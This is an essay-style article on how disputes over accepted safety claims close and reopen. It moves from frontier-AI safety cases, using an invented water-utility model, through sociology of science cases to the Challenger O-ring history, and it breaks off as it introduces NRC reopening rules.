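# Closing and reopening disputes over accepted safety claims

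## What an accepted safety claim is and how disputes about one end

A safety claim is a statement that a system, used in a specified way, will not cause more than a specified level of harm. Regulators, companies and public agencies act on such claims when they license a reactor, approve a drug, launch a rocket or release an artificial intelligence (AI) model to the public. After the decision to go ahead, people usually argue less about the claim, and later decisions rely on it. New evidence can still appear days or years later. Somebody must then judge whether it justifies reviewing the claim again, and whether the system may keep running in the meantime.

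Engineers, judges and drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) now face it too. Much of the vocabulary comes from sociologists and philosophers of science, who began in the 1970s to study how technical disputes end. They worked mainly on disputes among scientists, who can leave a question open for as long as they like, whereas a regulator has to decide on a pending application.

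### Claims, safety cases and defeaters

In an invented example, a developer wants to offer a new language model through a paid online service, and its staff worry that a criminal could use the model to break into a water utility's control system. Their safety claim is that offering the model through this service will not raise the yearly chance of such a break-in by more than a stated amount.

To support the claim, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the method from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Safety cases became established after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on checking designs against fixed rules. The paper describes a safety case as having an objective, arguments that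 the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the arguments and evidence hold. The burden of proof is on the developer, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

For the water utility, the objective is the stated limit on added risk. The argument is that an attacker needs help with one hard step, writing code that takes over the pump controllers, and that the model cannot write it. The evidence is a trial in which testers gave the model forty attempts on a replica of a utility's network, and it failed every time. The scope is this version of the model, on this service, with no further training by customers.

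Specialists call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require. A developer whose model can do the hard step needs a different argument, usually one based on safeguards, such as filters or monitoring, that keep a capable model from being used for harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case whose objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They also allow a margin for growth, which covers a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Once the model has outgrown that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. A safety case can therefore state from the start when it must be reviewed.

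A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Some defeaters concern the evidence. For example, the forty failures may reflect poor capability elicitation because the testers wrote clumsy prompts. Capability elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Other defeaters concern a step in the argument. Attackers may be able to buy the controller code ready-made and need the model only to find a way into the network. The most direct defeaters contradict the claim itself, as when someone breaks into a utility with the model's help.

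Another defeater is that forty failed attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate. Suppose the model succeeds on average once in every hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails forty times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent, so a model with this ability would pass the test about two times in three. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Forty failures are some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but they fall well short of showing that it "cannot do it".

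Critics have long worried that safety cases give false assurance, because a persuasive document is easier to produce than a sound one. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Acceptance, belief and closure

Suppose the developer's board reads the safety case, hears the point about the forty attempts and releases the model anyway. The board has now accepted the claim. Acceptance is the decision to let a system operate based on a safety claim, and not everyone has to believe the claim. One director may think the model is a little more dangerous than the safety case states but vote for release because the benefits look large. A tester may be sure the model is harmless but refuse to sign because forty attempts fall short of the company's standard. People can believe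 a claim to different degrees, but acceptance is a decision, and an outsider can look up when it was made, who made it and what it covers.

Closure is the end of active dispute over a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp insists on this distinction in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), where closure means the termination of a controversy. The everyday word doesn't distinguish an ending that resolves the matter from one that stops short of resolution or of truth. The argument over the water utility could close because better tests convinced everybody, or because the one persistent critic took a job elsewhere.

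Closure and acceptance can also occur without each other. The board may release the model while its testers are still arguing, and the argument may die down without the board ruling on the point at issue. Reopening means formally reconsidering an accepted claim, so it requires that the claim was accepted, but not that the argument about it had stopped.

### Lists of endings

From 1978 to 1982, a US research programme brought together more than thirty scholars to study how scientific controversies end. Engelhardt and Caplan published the results in *Scientific controversies* (1987), including Beauchamp's chapter and one by the philosopher Ernan McMullin. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) summarises Beauchamp's and McMullin's lists of ways controversies end, then discusses the long dispute over the sweetener saccharin.

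In Vallverdú's summary, McMullin distinguishes three ways a dispute can end. In resolution, it ends for reasons that bear on what is true. In closure, it ends because of other factors, such as politics or ethics. For example, a new law or a court can end it. McMullin uses "closure" only for this second kind of ending. In abandonment, everyone drops the matter, often because the people who cared about it have died.

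The line between epistemic and other factors is less clear than the list suggests. McMullin (1981), in *The Rational and the Social*, had already divided epistemic factors into standard and non-standard ones. Vallverdú explains the non-standard ones as considerations that guide scientists but are not yet on any official list of criteria. An example might be a physicist's sense that a certain colleague's experiments usually work. McMullin wanted a position between philosophers who presume that scientists follow standard rational criteria and sociologists who set no limit to social explanation.

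Beauchamp distinguishes five senses of closure, and Vallverdú describes them as follows.

- Closure by sound argument comes when a decisive argument, resting on valid rules of evidence and inference, settles the question.
- Closure by consensus comes when the parties accept that the results are good enough to stop, though no single argument is final.
- Procedural closure comes when people have completed a set of steps that someone designed in advance for ending the dispute. Whether every party then accepts the outcome is another matter.
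- Natural death is McMullin's abandonment: researchers drift to newer problems and leave the old one unsolved.
- Closure by negotiation is a bargain, in which the parties agree on an ending that serves their interests as well as their views of the evidence.

The dispute over saccharin, discovered in 1878, ended in several of these ways, but most of the endings did not last. Harvey Wiley, the leading American toxicologist of his day, told President Theodore Roosevelt in 1907 that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him daily, answered that anybody who said so was "an idiot", and it stayed on the American market. European governments had banned it, partly to protect their revenue from sugar. They allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it between the wars. These changes had more to do with sugar than with toxicology. In 1977 American authorities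 questioned saccharin's safety again, under a law that required food additives to carry zero risk. Vallverdú dates the end of the controversy to 2000.

He also adds his own kind of ending, the mimetic, in which an agency copies the decision of a more prestigious one without checking the evidence behind it. Within 72 hours of the United States banning another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, Sweden and Finland were preparing to do the same. Counting the agencies on each side would have overstated the number of independent judgements.

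Who ends a dispute, and by what right, matters a good deal for safety decisions. Neither list sorts endings that way, but the following four categories do. In consensus, specialists come to agree. In closure by authority, a recognised body rules on the merits. In exhaustion, the parties stop arguing. In closure by fiat, someone with power decides without settling the argument, as Roosevelt did. The older terms roughly match these four categories.

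| Way of closing | McMullin's term | Beauchamp's term | How it might happen to the water-utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Resolution | Sound argument, consensus | Testers repeat the trial with stronger prompts and both sides accept the result |
| Authority | Closure, where a court or agency weighs the evidence | Procedural closure | A regulator examines the forty attempts and rules that they suffice |
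| Exhaustion | Abandonment | Natural death, some negotiation | Critics turn their attention to the next model |
| Fiat | Closure, by law or order | No close match | The chief executive orders the release and ends the discussion |

Negotiation is hard to classify. It resembles exhaustion because the parties stop, but they stop on agreed terms, and if a regulator endorses those terms, the ending is closer to authority. Authority and fiat are also easy to confuse, because both involve a person or body with the power to decide. The difference is whether they judged the evidence on its merits. Published reasons help outsiders tell which it was, though a losing party will often say that the reasons were a cover. Allan Mazur, one of the first to study such public disputes, held that they close once government settles on a political position, whether or not scientists have settled on theirs.

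### Weber's gravitational waves

Of the ways a dispute can end, consensus seems to depend most on evidence. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent more than forty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, argued that even in their field evidence alone cannot settle a dispute.

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space-time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar, which he hung in a vacuum and shielded from tremors with a stack of lead and rubber. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Because noise shakes the bar too, Weber ran two bars in different places and looked for peaks that appeared in both at once. He then shifted one record in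 time and compared the two again, which showed how many coincidences chance alone would produce.

In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting gravitational radiation about seven times a day, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's lecture slides on Collins's book *Changing Order*. That was about a thousand times more than general relativity led physicists to expect, and a universe that radiated so much energy would soon have burned itself up. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber found fault with all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

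Collins calls the difficulty the experimenters' regress. It runs like this:

1. To find out whether waves of this strength reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
2. Building a good detector is a skill that no set of instructions fully conveys, so nobody can certify one simply by checking it against a manual.
3. The usual sign of a well-run experiment is that it gives the right result.
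4. The right result is a run of detections if the waves are there and silence if they are not, and that is exactly what the physicists disagree about.
5. Each side can therefore dismiss the other's detector as a bad one, and the argument returns to the first step.

In routine work the circle goes unnoticed because everyone already knows the right answer. If a student finds that water boils at 60 degrees at sea level, everyone concludes that the student made a mistake. The circle becomes noticeable when the answer itself is in question, as it may be for testers who must decide whether failed attempts show a weak model or weak elicitation.

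Between 1972 and 1975, Collins asked physicists how they judged the competing experiments. They mentioned the experimenters' honesty and intelligence, their record of past failures, the size and prestige of their universities, whether they worked in industry, and even their nationality. Collins concluded from their answers that no set of scientific criteria could establish who was right. Feiten reasonably objects that people may use this kind of gossip as a shortcut even when better criteria exist, so the physicists' answers do not prove that such criteria were missing.

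One way out of the circle is calibration, which means feeding an instrument a known signal and seeing whether it responds. Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded him to do the same. The comparison suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins points out that this works only if the pulse resembles a gravitational wave closely enough. One researcher disputed the method because a pulse strikes one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on the whole of it, and he tried to calibrate his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber conceded a good part of his case by accepting the pulses.

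The dispute over Weber's claims ended around 1975. Collins credits much of this to a physicist he calls Q, who set out to end the dispute and published his negative result in unusually forceful terms. A member of Q's group told Collins that an ordinary paper would have been ignored. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) writes that negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claims, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

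### Persuasion, redefinition and cost

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker extended this kind of analysis from physics to technology, where a dispute can end without a decisive test. One ending they describe is closure by persuasion, also called rhetorical closure, in which the people concerned come to see the problem as solved, whether or not it is. Q's forceful paper worked partly in this way. Another is closure by redefinition. According to Vallverdú's summary of Bijker, the parties decide that the dispute arose from a badly posed problem and end it by posing a different one. *Controversy and Closure* (Beder 1991) used both ideas, together with negotiation, sound argument and loss of interest, to analyse the dispute over sewage on Sydney's beaches, which brought almost a quarter of a million people to a protest concert at Bondi in 1989.

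Redefinition is especially easy to miss in a safety dispute. Suppose that a researcher gets the water-utility model to write the controller code, and the developer responds with a filter that blocks such requests. The argument then shifts to the filter. Even if the filter works very well, the board accepted the claim that the model could not write the code, and nobody has formally withdrawn that claim. Other decisions that relied on it, such as a looser rule for staff who use the model without the filter, stay in force.

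Bruno Latour, another sociologist of science, argued that a party closes a dispute in its favor by gathering allies, among them funders, industries, news media and earlier disputes that have already closed, until dissenters can no longer muster the money or intellectual effort to keep the question open. Reopening it remains possible, but a dissenter would have to undo everything that has since come to depend on the answer, which takes more money and effort each year.

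Weber's later career fits the description. His critics had accused him of adjusting the threshold for counting a signal until he got the most favourable result. In 1976 he and his collaborators published a reply showing an excess of coincidences above three standard deviations over a wide range of thresholds. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, a history of Weber's work after the rejection, found that no physicist tried to answer it. Two of Weber's papers from 1976 and 1977 were cited seven times in total up to 1981, never very favourably. Two physicists who published a further negative result in 1978 remarked that it had long been obvious that Weber's pulses did not exist. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000.

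### How much of the work evidence does

Franklin objects that accounts like these explain the end of a dispute by reputations, alliances and forceful prose, and leave out the possibility that one side had better evidence. In Weber's case, the groups that found nothing had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They also ran Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. With their own method, they could detect pulses of known energy inserted into their detectors. Weber could not, and neither could they when they used his method. Weber admitted that a programming error had generated false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

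Weber suggested that a bar might sometimes release stored energy and so respond more strongly than theory allowed. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this in 1973 by injecting pulses too small to register. None of the pulses became visible in a two-month run.

Collins can reply to some of this. Every calibration assumes that the test signal resembles the real one, and Weber did argue that the true waves must be longer pulses than his critics imagined. But this defence becomes harder to sustain because it does not explain why Weber's own method found nothing in his critics' data, and Franklin notes that Weber never offered an explanation. Franklin has the stronger case on why physicists rejected the detections, while Collins better explains why the dispute ended when it did and why the 1976 paper went unanswered. Franklin thinks that perhaps the only way to check that paper would have been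 for another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data, which would have taken much less work than building a detector.

Collins's position is also milder than his critics sometimes assume. He first thought he was showing that the physical world is a social construct, but by 1981 he had concluded that nobody could prove this. He kept a rule of method, that a sociologist who asks why scientists believe something may not answer "because it is true", since that answer stops the inquiry too soon. He allows that nature may force the right conclusion in the long run, but says that in the short run data do not decide a question while competent people are still willing to argue. When a far more sensitive instrument registered gravitational waves in September 2015, Collins was convinced within days. The detection did not vindicate Weber, who had reported a thousand times too many waves.

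In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a "compromise model" of how scientific debates close. It combines significant elements of rationalist accounts, which explain closure by reasons, and antirationalist accounts, which explain it by social forces. The model sets several conditions and succeeds only to the extent that real episodes meet them. In *Kitcher's Compromise*, Shanahan (1997) tested it on a major change in biology, the rejection in the 1960s of naive group selectionism, which is roughly the idea that traits spread because they benefit the group rather than the individual. He judged that the model's weaknesses in this case exemplify problems facing any philosophical model of scientific change, and he recommended that historians expect less from such models.

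Shanahan's caution applies even more to safety claims, because statutes, deadlines and money also affect how disputes about them end. A general theory of closure will not determine in advance how strong the evidence against a reactor or a language model must be. An investigator can use the theory to decide which explanations to look for, but then has to examine the record of the particular dispute.

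### When the losers dispute the ending

People who lose an argument about safety often deny that it ended properly. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards (1995) show that the answer depends heavily on the observer's approach. Their example is the claim by Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer or ease its symptoms. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran randomised controlled trials in 1979 and 1985, and neither found a benefit.

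A positivist analyst, in Martin and Richards's terms, accepts the verdict of mainstream science that the trials refuted Pauling, and tries to explain only why he and his followers persisted. An analyst of group politics sees cancer researchers and the National Cancer Institute opposing Pauling's allies in the health-food industry and the holistic health movement, and attributes the outcome to the two coalitions' resources. A constructivist, who studies how scientists persuade one another, examines the design of the trials and finds that the Mayo researchers based it on their own idea of how a cancer drug should work. A structural analyst looks at the wider arrangement of power and sees vitamin C as a threat to a profession and an industry built on surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, because it is cheap, nobody can patent it and patients can take it without a doctor.

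Martin and Richards prefer to combine these approaches. They hold that the trials did not disprove Pauling and Cameron's specific claims. In their view, orthodox medicine brought about a "political closure" by denying Pauling a professional platform and funding and by blocking further trials. A defender of the Mayo Clinic would call the same events closure by sound argument. The parties therefore disagree about how the dispute was closed as well as about whether the vitamin works.

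Their account has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. They say that treating both sides of a dispute alike in practice supports the side with less scientific standing. Two negative randomised trials are strong evidence against a treatment, and an analyst who thinks they were badly designed needs a better trial more than a sociological study of the first two. However, an outsider can examine the complaint about blocked trials without knowing whether vitamin C works, by asking whether Pauling had any route to a further hearing and what he would have had to show to get one.

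### Four questions for comparing cases

Neither Weber nor Pauling could point to a written rule that entitled him to a new hearing. Licensing bodies and courts often have such rules. Finality is the legal rule that a decision stands unless someone meets stated conditions for changing it. It protects people who have relied on the decision and spares the authorities from hearing the same objection every year. It also gives dissenters a known standard to meet, which Weber lacked. Other organisations reopen claims without a rule, or write one after the first crisis. Four questions make these arrangements comparable.

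A trigger is an event or finding that obliges or entitles someone to ask for a dispute to be reopened. It can be an accident, an inspection result, a new analysis of old data or a scheduled date. For the water-utility model, it might be a successful break-in or the day the model exceeds the margin in its safety case. Some triggers work automatically, while others depend on someone who notices the problem and has the standing to raise it.

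The reopening threshold is how strong and how important new evidence must be before anyone reconsiders the claim. Evidence can meet one requirement without meeting the other. An anonymous report that the model has opened a utility's valves is weak evidence of a grave problem, while a careful proof that the testers miscounted one attempt out of forty is strong evidence of a trivial one. A lower threshold leaves fewer false claims standing, but it takes more effort and lets a determined opponent keep a sound system in permanent review.

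**Who decided?** Finding a defeater, reviewing it and acting on it may fall to three different parties or to one. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which a developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives the result; a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. An outside reviewer may find a fatal flaw but have no power to act on it. A developer that rules on objections to its own model can act, but it also has a stake in the outcome.

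An interim measure is a restriction or suspension that applies while a reopened claim is under review. A claim can be reopened without one. The developer could leave the water-utility model online during the review, limit it to vetted customers, or withdraw it. If the model stays online and the doubt proves correct, some of the harm happens during the review. If the developer withdraws the model and the doubt proves unfounded, customers lose a service they relied on, and people will be less patient with the next person who raises a doubt.

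## The Challenger O-rings: a problem closed on paper

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued about that joint since 1977. NASA had a written rule for stopping launches over an unsolved problem, and had applied it to the booster seals six months before the accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the history through memos, review charts and testimony.

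### The joint and the accepted claim

Crews at the launch site built each booster by stacking four steel segments filled with solid fuel. The rim of each upper segment slid into a U-shaped groove on the segment below, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup, ran around the booster to seal the gap. Each ring was 0.28 inches thick. Engineers called these connections field joints. At ignition, hot gas pushed against a layer of protective putty, which compressed the air behind it and forced the primary ring into the gap.

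The seal had to form within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had expected pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but a 1977 test with pressurised water showed the metal bending apart by up to 0.052 inches. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. In a January 1979 memo, they called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the size of the movement. In August 1985 the two sides were still planning a "referee test" to settle the dispute, and the test was unfinished when Challenger made its last flight.

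NASA nevertheless had to classify the joint, and on 24 November 1980 it chose Criticality 1R, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that a backup existed. The accepted safety claim was therefore that the secondary ring would hold if the primary ring leaked. In the same entry, NASA conceded that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring did not work above that pressure. On 17 December 1982 they changed the rating to Criticality 1, which meant that the joint had no backup.

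NASA's rules required systems of this kind to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next shuttle flight. Two other managers said NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

NASA had reopened its claim and accepted a weaker one, that the primary ring would hold by itself. Many of the people involved still believed the old claim. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for relying on one ring, told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." Several NASA managers thought the backup would work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the field joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

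### Erosion and the launch constraint

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint. Marshall did not enter the damage in its tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight.

Damage appeared again in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5 per cent. Marshall concluded in its entry for 8 March 1984 that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". A later test showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

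In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints, and a secondary O-ring showed heat damage for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this leakage more likely, but judged that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's project managers saw an 18-page analysis, but the top-level review on 21 February received a single page that did not mention temperature.

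The flight of April 1985 produced worse damage in a nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster. The primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring eroded by 0.032 inches. That February, Thiokol had forecast maximum erosion of 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary.

In July, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a problem remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the investigators that the constraint required him to present the latest observations at each flight review and check that they stayed within past experience.

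His reason for continuing was that the old leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, had let putty hide a faulty ring. Raising the pressure to 200 would expose such a fault. Both organisations knew that the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, giving hot gas a path to the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 88 per cent of the flights where they had been checked at 200 pounds.

The constraint was also a poor interim measure because Marshall recorded it against the nozzle joint, where the backup was more reliable, and imposed none on the field joints. When the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the panel, asked why, Mulloy said he had not really thought about it. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had warned in a memo of 31 July 1985 that the same sequence in a field joint would be "a jump ball" and that failure would cost lives.

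NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers above it, and Marshall did not. Headquarters did receive a detailed briefing on the erosion on 19 August, along with advice that it was safe to continue flying. The Rogers Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require NASA to correct the erosion problem before the next flight.

### How the problem became "closed"

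Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but by December 1985 the group had made little progress. It had run one hot-gas test, and the first results suggested that the test chamber needed a redesign. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager on the project, was telling colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint.

In a telephone meeting that month, Marshall staff asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering, who had written in September that the seals needed "priority attention". On 6 December Russell drafted a request for closure that gave 17 reasons, including tests that nobody had yet done. His superior, Allan McDonald, sent a request to Marshall on 10 December, noting that a full solution would take some time.

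Normally a problem closed after engineers had corrected it and verified the correction, and the review board had agreed. When the panel's chairman asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Staff at Marshall marked the problem reports "contractor closure received" on 18 December. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, they added "problem is considered closed". Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the entries were a mistake.

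Mulloy blamed the mistake for the constraint being left out of Challenger's flight readiness review, but the dates do not support his explanation. According to the Rogers Commission, the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the final entry. The December entry may have had some effect, but the investigators also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the review briefings for earlier flights.

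A tracking system can therefore record closure when neither the evidence nor anyone's agreement has changed. The two managers with the power to decide said they had decided against closing the problem, so this was not even closure by fiat. The entry still had a practical effect because quality staff used the list of open problems to warn reviewers what they had to address. According to Wear, they gave no warning about the rings before Challenger's flight.

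### The eve of launch

Thiokol had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January. On the afternoon of 27 January, its engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. They wanted the certification reconsidered, and at 8:45 that evening they joined a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site.

They argued that cold would slow the primary ring. In a bench test the previous year, Thiokol had squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved them apart. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. A field joint opened fully in about 0.6 seconds. Boisjoly added that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease. He also described the January 1985 flight, where jet-black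 soot had covered a 110-degree arc of the joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53 degrees.

The engineers' case faced serious objections. A flight in October 1985 had leaked soot past its primary rings at 75 degrees. Thiokol had also run two tests at 30 degrees in which a ring sealed, although in a test rig rather than a joint. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked, and could say only that the launch would be "away from goodness" in the data they had. NASA officials later told the investigators that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

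Mulloy objected that NASA's launch rules set no minimum joint temperature. Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and the new rule might keep the shuttle grounded until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty.

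Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said that managers had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and at about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended launching. It argued that the primary ring could withstand losing three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Thiokol was again relying on the backup that NASA had removed from the rating in 1982. The backup was most likely to work in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, and the engineers feared that a cold primary ring would use up that time.

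The managers had also reversed the burden of proof. In a flight readiness review, a contractor has to show that its hardware is ready, and doubt counts against flying. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, agreed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he did not notice the change until several days later.

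Damaged joints on earlier flights had held, so nobody could prove that the joint would leak at 30 degrees, but nobody could prove that it would seal either. That uncertainty would usually have been a reason to wait, but reversing the burden of proof made it a reason to launch.

The attempt to reopen the claim never reached the officials with final authority over the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to refer it higher. Around 11:30 Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the rings. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree advice.

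### The missing flights

When the participants discussed temperature, they looked only at flights with damaged rings. Field joints had been damaged at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees, with no obvious pattern, and the leak at 75 degrees seemed to refute Boisjoly. But to tell whether damage was more common in the cold, the engineers also needed to look at the flights without damage, most of which had launched in warm weather.

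The Rogers Commission put the flights without joint damage back into the comparison. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above. One of the twenty lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. The table below leaves that flight out and adds two other counts from the published flight records.

| Flights with O-ring damage | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
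|---|---|---|
| Field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Field joints, only flights after the leak check rose to 200 pounds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

If the seven flights with field-joint damage were a random selection from the 23, the chance that they would include all four cold ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. Higher leak-check pressure could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after the pressure was raised. But even among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, the chance is about 1 in 90. An analyst who included the nozzle joints would have seen a much weaker pattern, with a chance of about 1 in 9.

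These odds somewhat overstate the case, since the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. The most recent cold flight had launched only on 12 January, and Marshall had not yet entered its damage in the tracking system. Without that flight, all three remaining cold flights had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones.

The full record would have supported Boisjoly's claim that cold made damage more likely. But it could not have justified a limit of exactly 53 degrees, or shown how likely disaster was at Challenger's joint temperature, which investigators later estimated at about 30 degrees. No shuttle had flown in such cold, and none of the earlier damaged joints had failed completely.

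### Pressure, routine and uncertainty

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the panel's wider verdict that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Pressure from managers plausibly explains Thiokol's change of advice within half an hour and the request to clear old problems off the list, though Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him. It explains less convincingly why engineers as well as managers accepted erosion during the four years before. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, because tests showed that the rings kept contact in the first moments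 after ignition.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group repeatedly reinterprets evidence that departs from its expectations until it regards the departure as normal. In her account, the group found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, accepted the risk and flew again. Each acceptance then became part of the standard for judging the next anomaly. She argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules. A waiver, for instance, was an official procedure with paperwork and signatures.

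Her account fits the erosion record closely. Engineers measured the damage, calculated a limit, tested a ring beyond that limit and presented the result for approval. Her account also suggests how the burden of proof could shift without anyone intending it. Marshall habitually challenged its contractor's evidence, and Hardy said the discussion that night resembled many earlier ones. Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. When it argued for delay, the people who wanted to wait faced the same demand for hard numbers.

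Rule-following does not explain everything, since Marshall broke a written rule when it kept the launch constraint from senior managers, and closing an uncorrected problem went against normal procedure. Vaughan attributes much of the failure to pass information upwards to structural secrecy, her term for the way specialisation and hierarchy keep people from seeing what others know. This is plausible for the 18-page analysis that shrank to one page, but less persuasive for Reinartz, who knew of Thiokol's objection and chose not to pass it on.

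Harry Collins, who had studied the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, wrote about Challenger with Trevor Pinch in *The Golem at Large* (1998). Drawing heavily on Vaughan, they argued that nobody knew before the launch whether the O-rings would fail, and they rejected the story that engineers knew the truth and managers ignored it. In their reading, experienced people on both sides were interpreting incomplete evidence, and the dissenters' case looks conclusive only in hindsight.

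This describes the technical argument on the teleconference well. The 75-degree flight weakened Boisjoly's case, and the tests at 30 degrees favoured launching. But some of the uncertainty was avoidable, because Thiokol and NASA already had the records of most of the undamaged flights and had not compared them with those of the damaged ones. The remaining doubt was also a stronger reason to delay than to launch, since an unnecessary delay would have wasted time and money, while a failed joint would kill the crew. Uncertainty also does little to explain the entry of 23 January, because nobody weighed the evidence before making it.

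## Three Mile Island and Diablo Canyon: the legal test for reopening a reactor licensing record

Thiokol's engineers had one evening to get the boosters' certification reconsidered, and they had no rule for how much evidence would be enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors in the United States, has such a rule. When people who live near a plant object to a licence, a board of legal and technical judges hears evidence from both sides and eventually closes the record of that evidence. Someone who learns something new afterwards has to file a motion to reopen the record.

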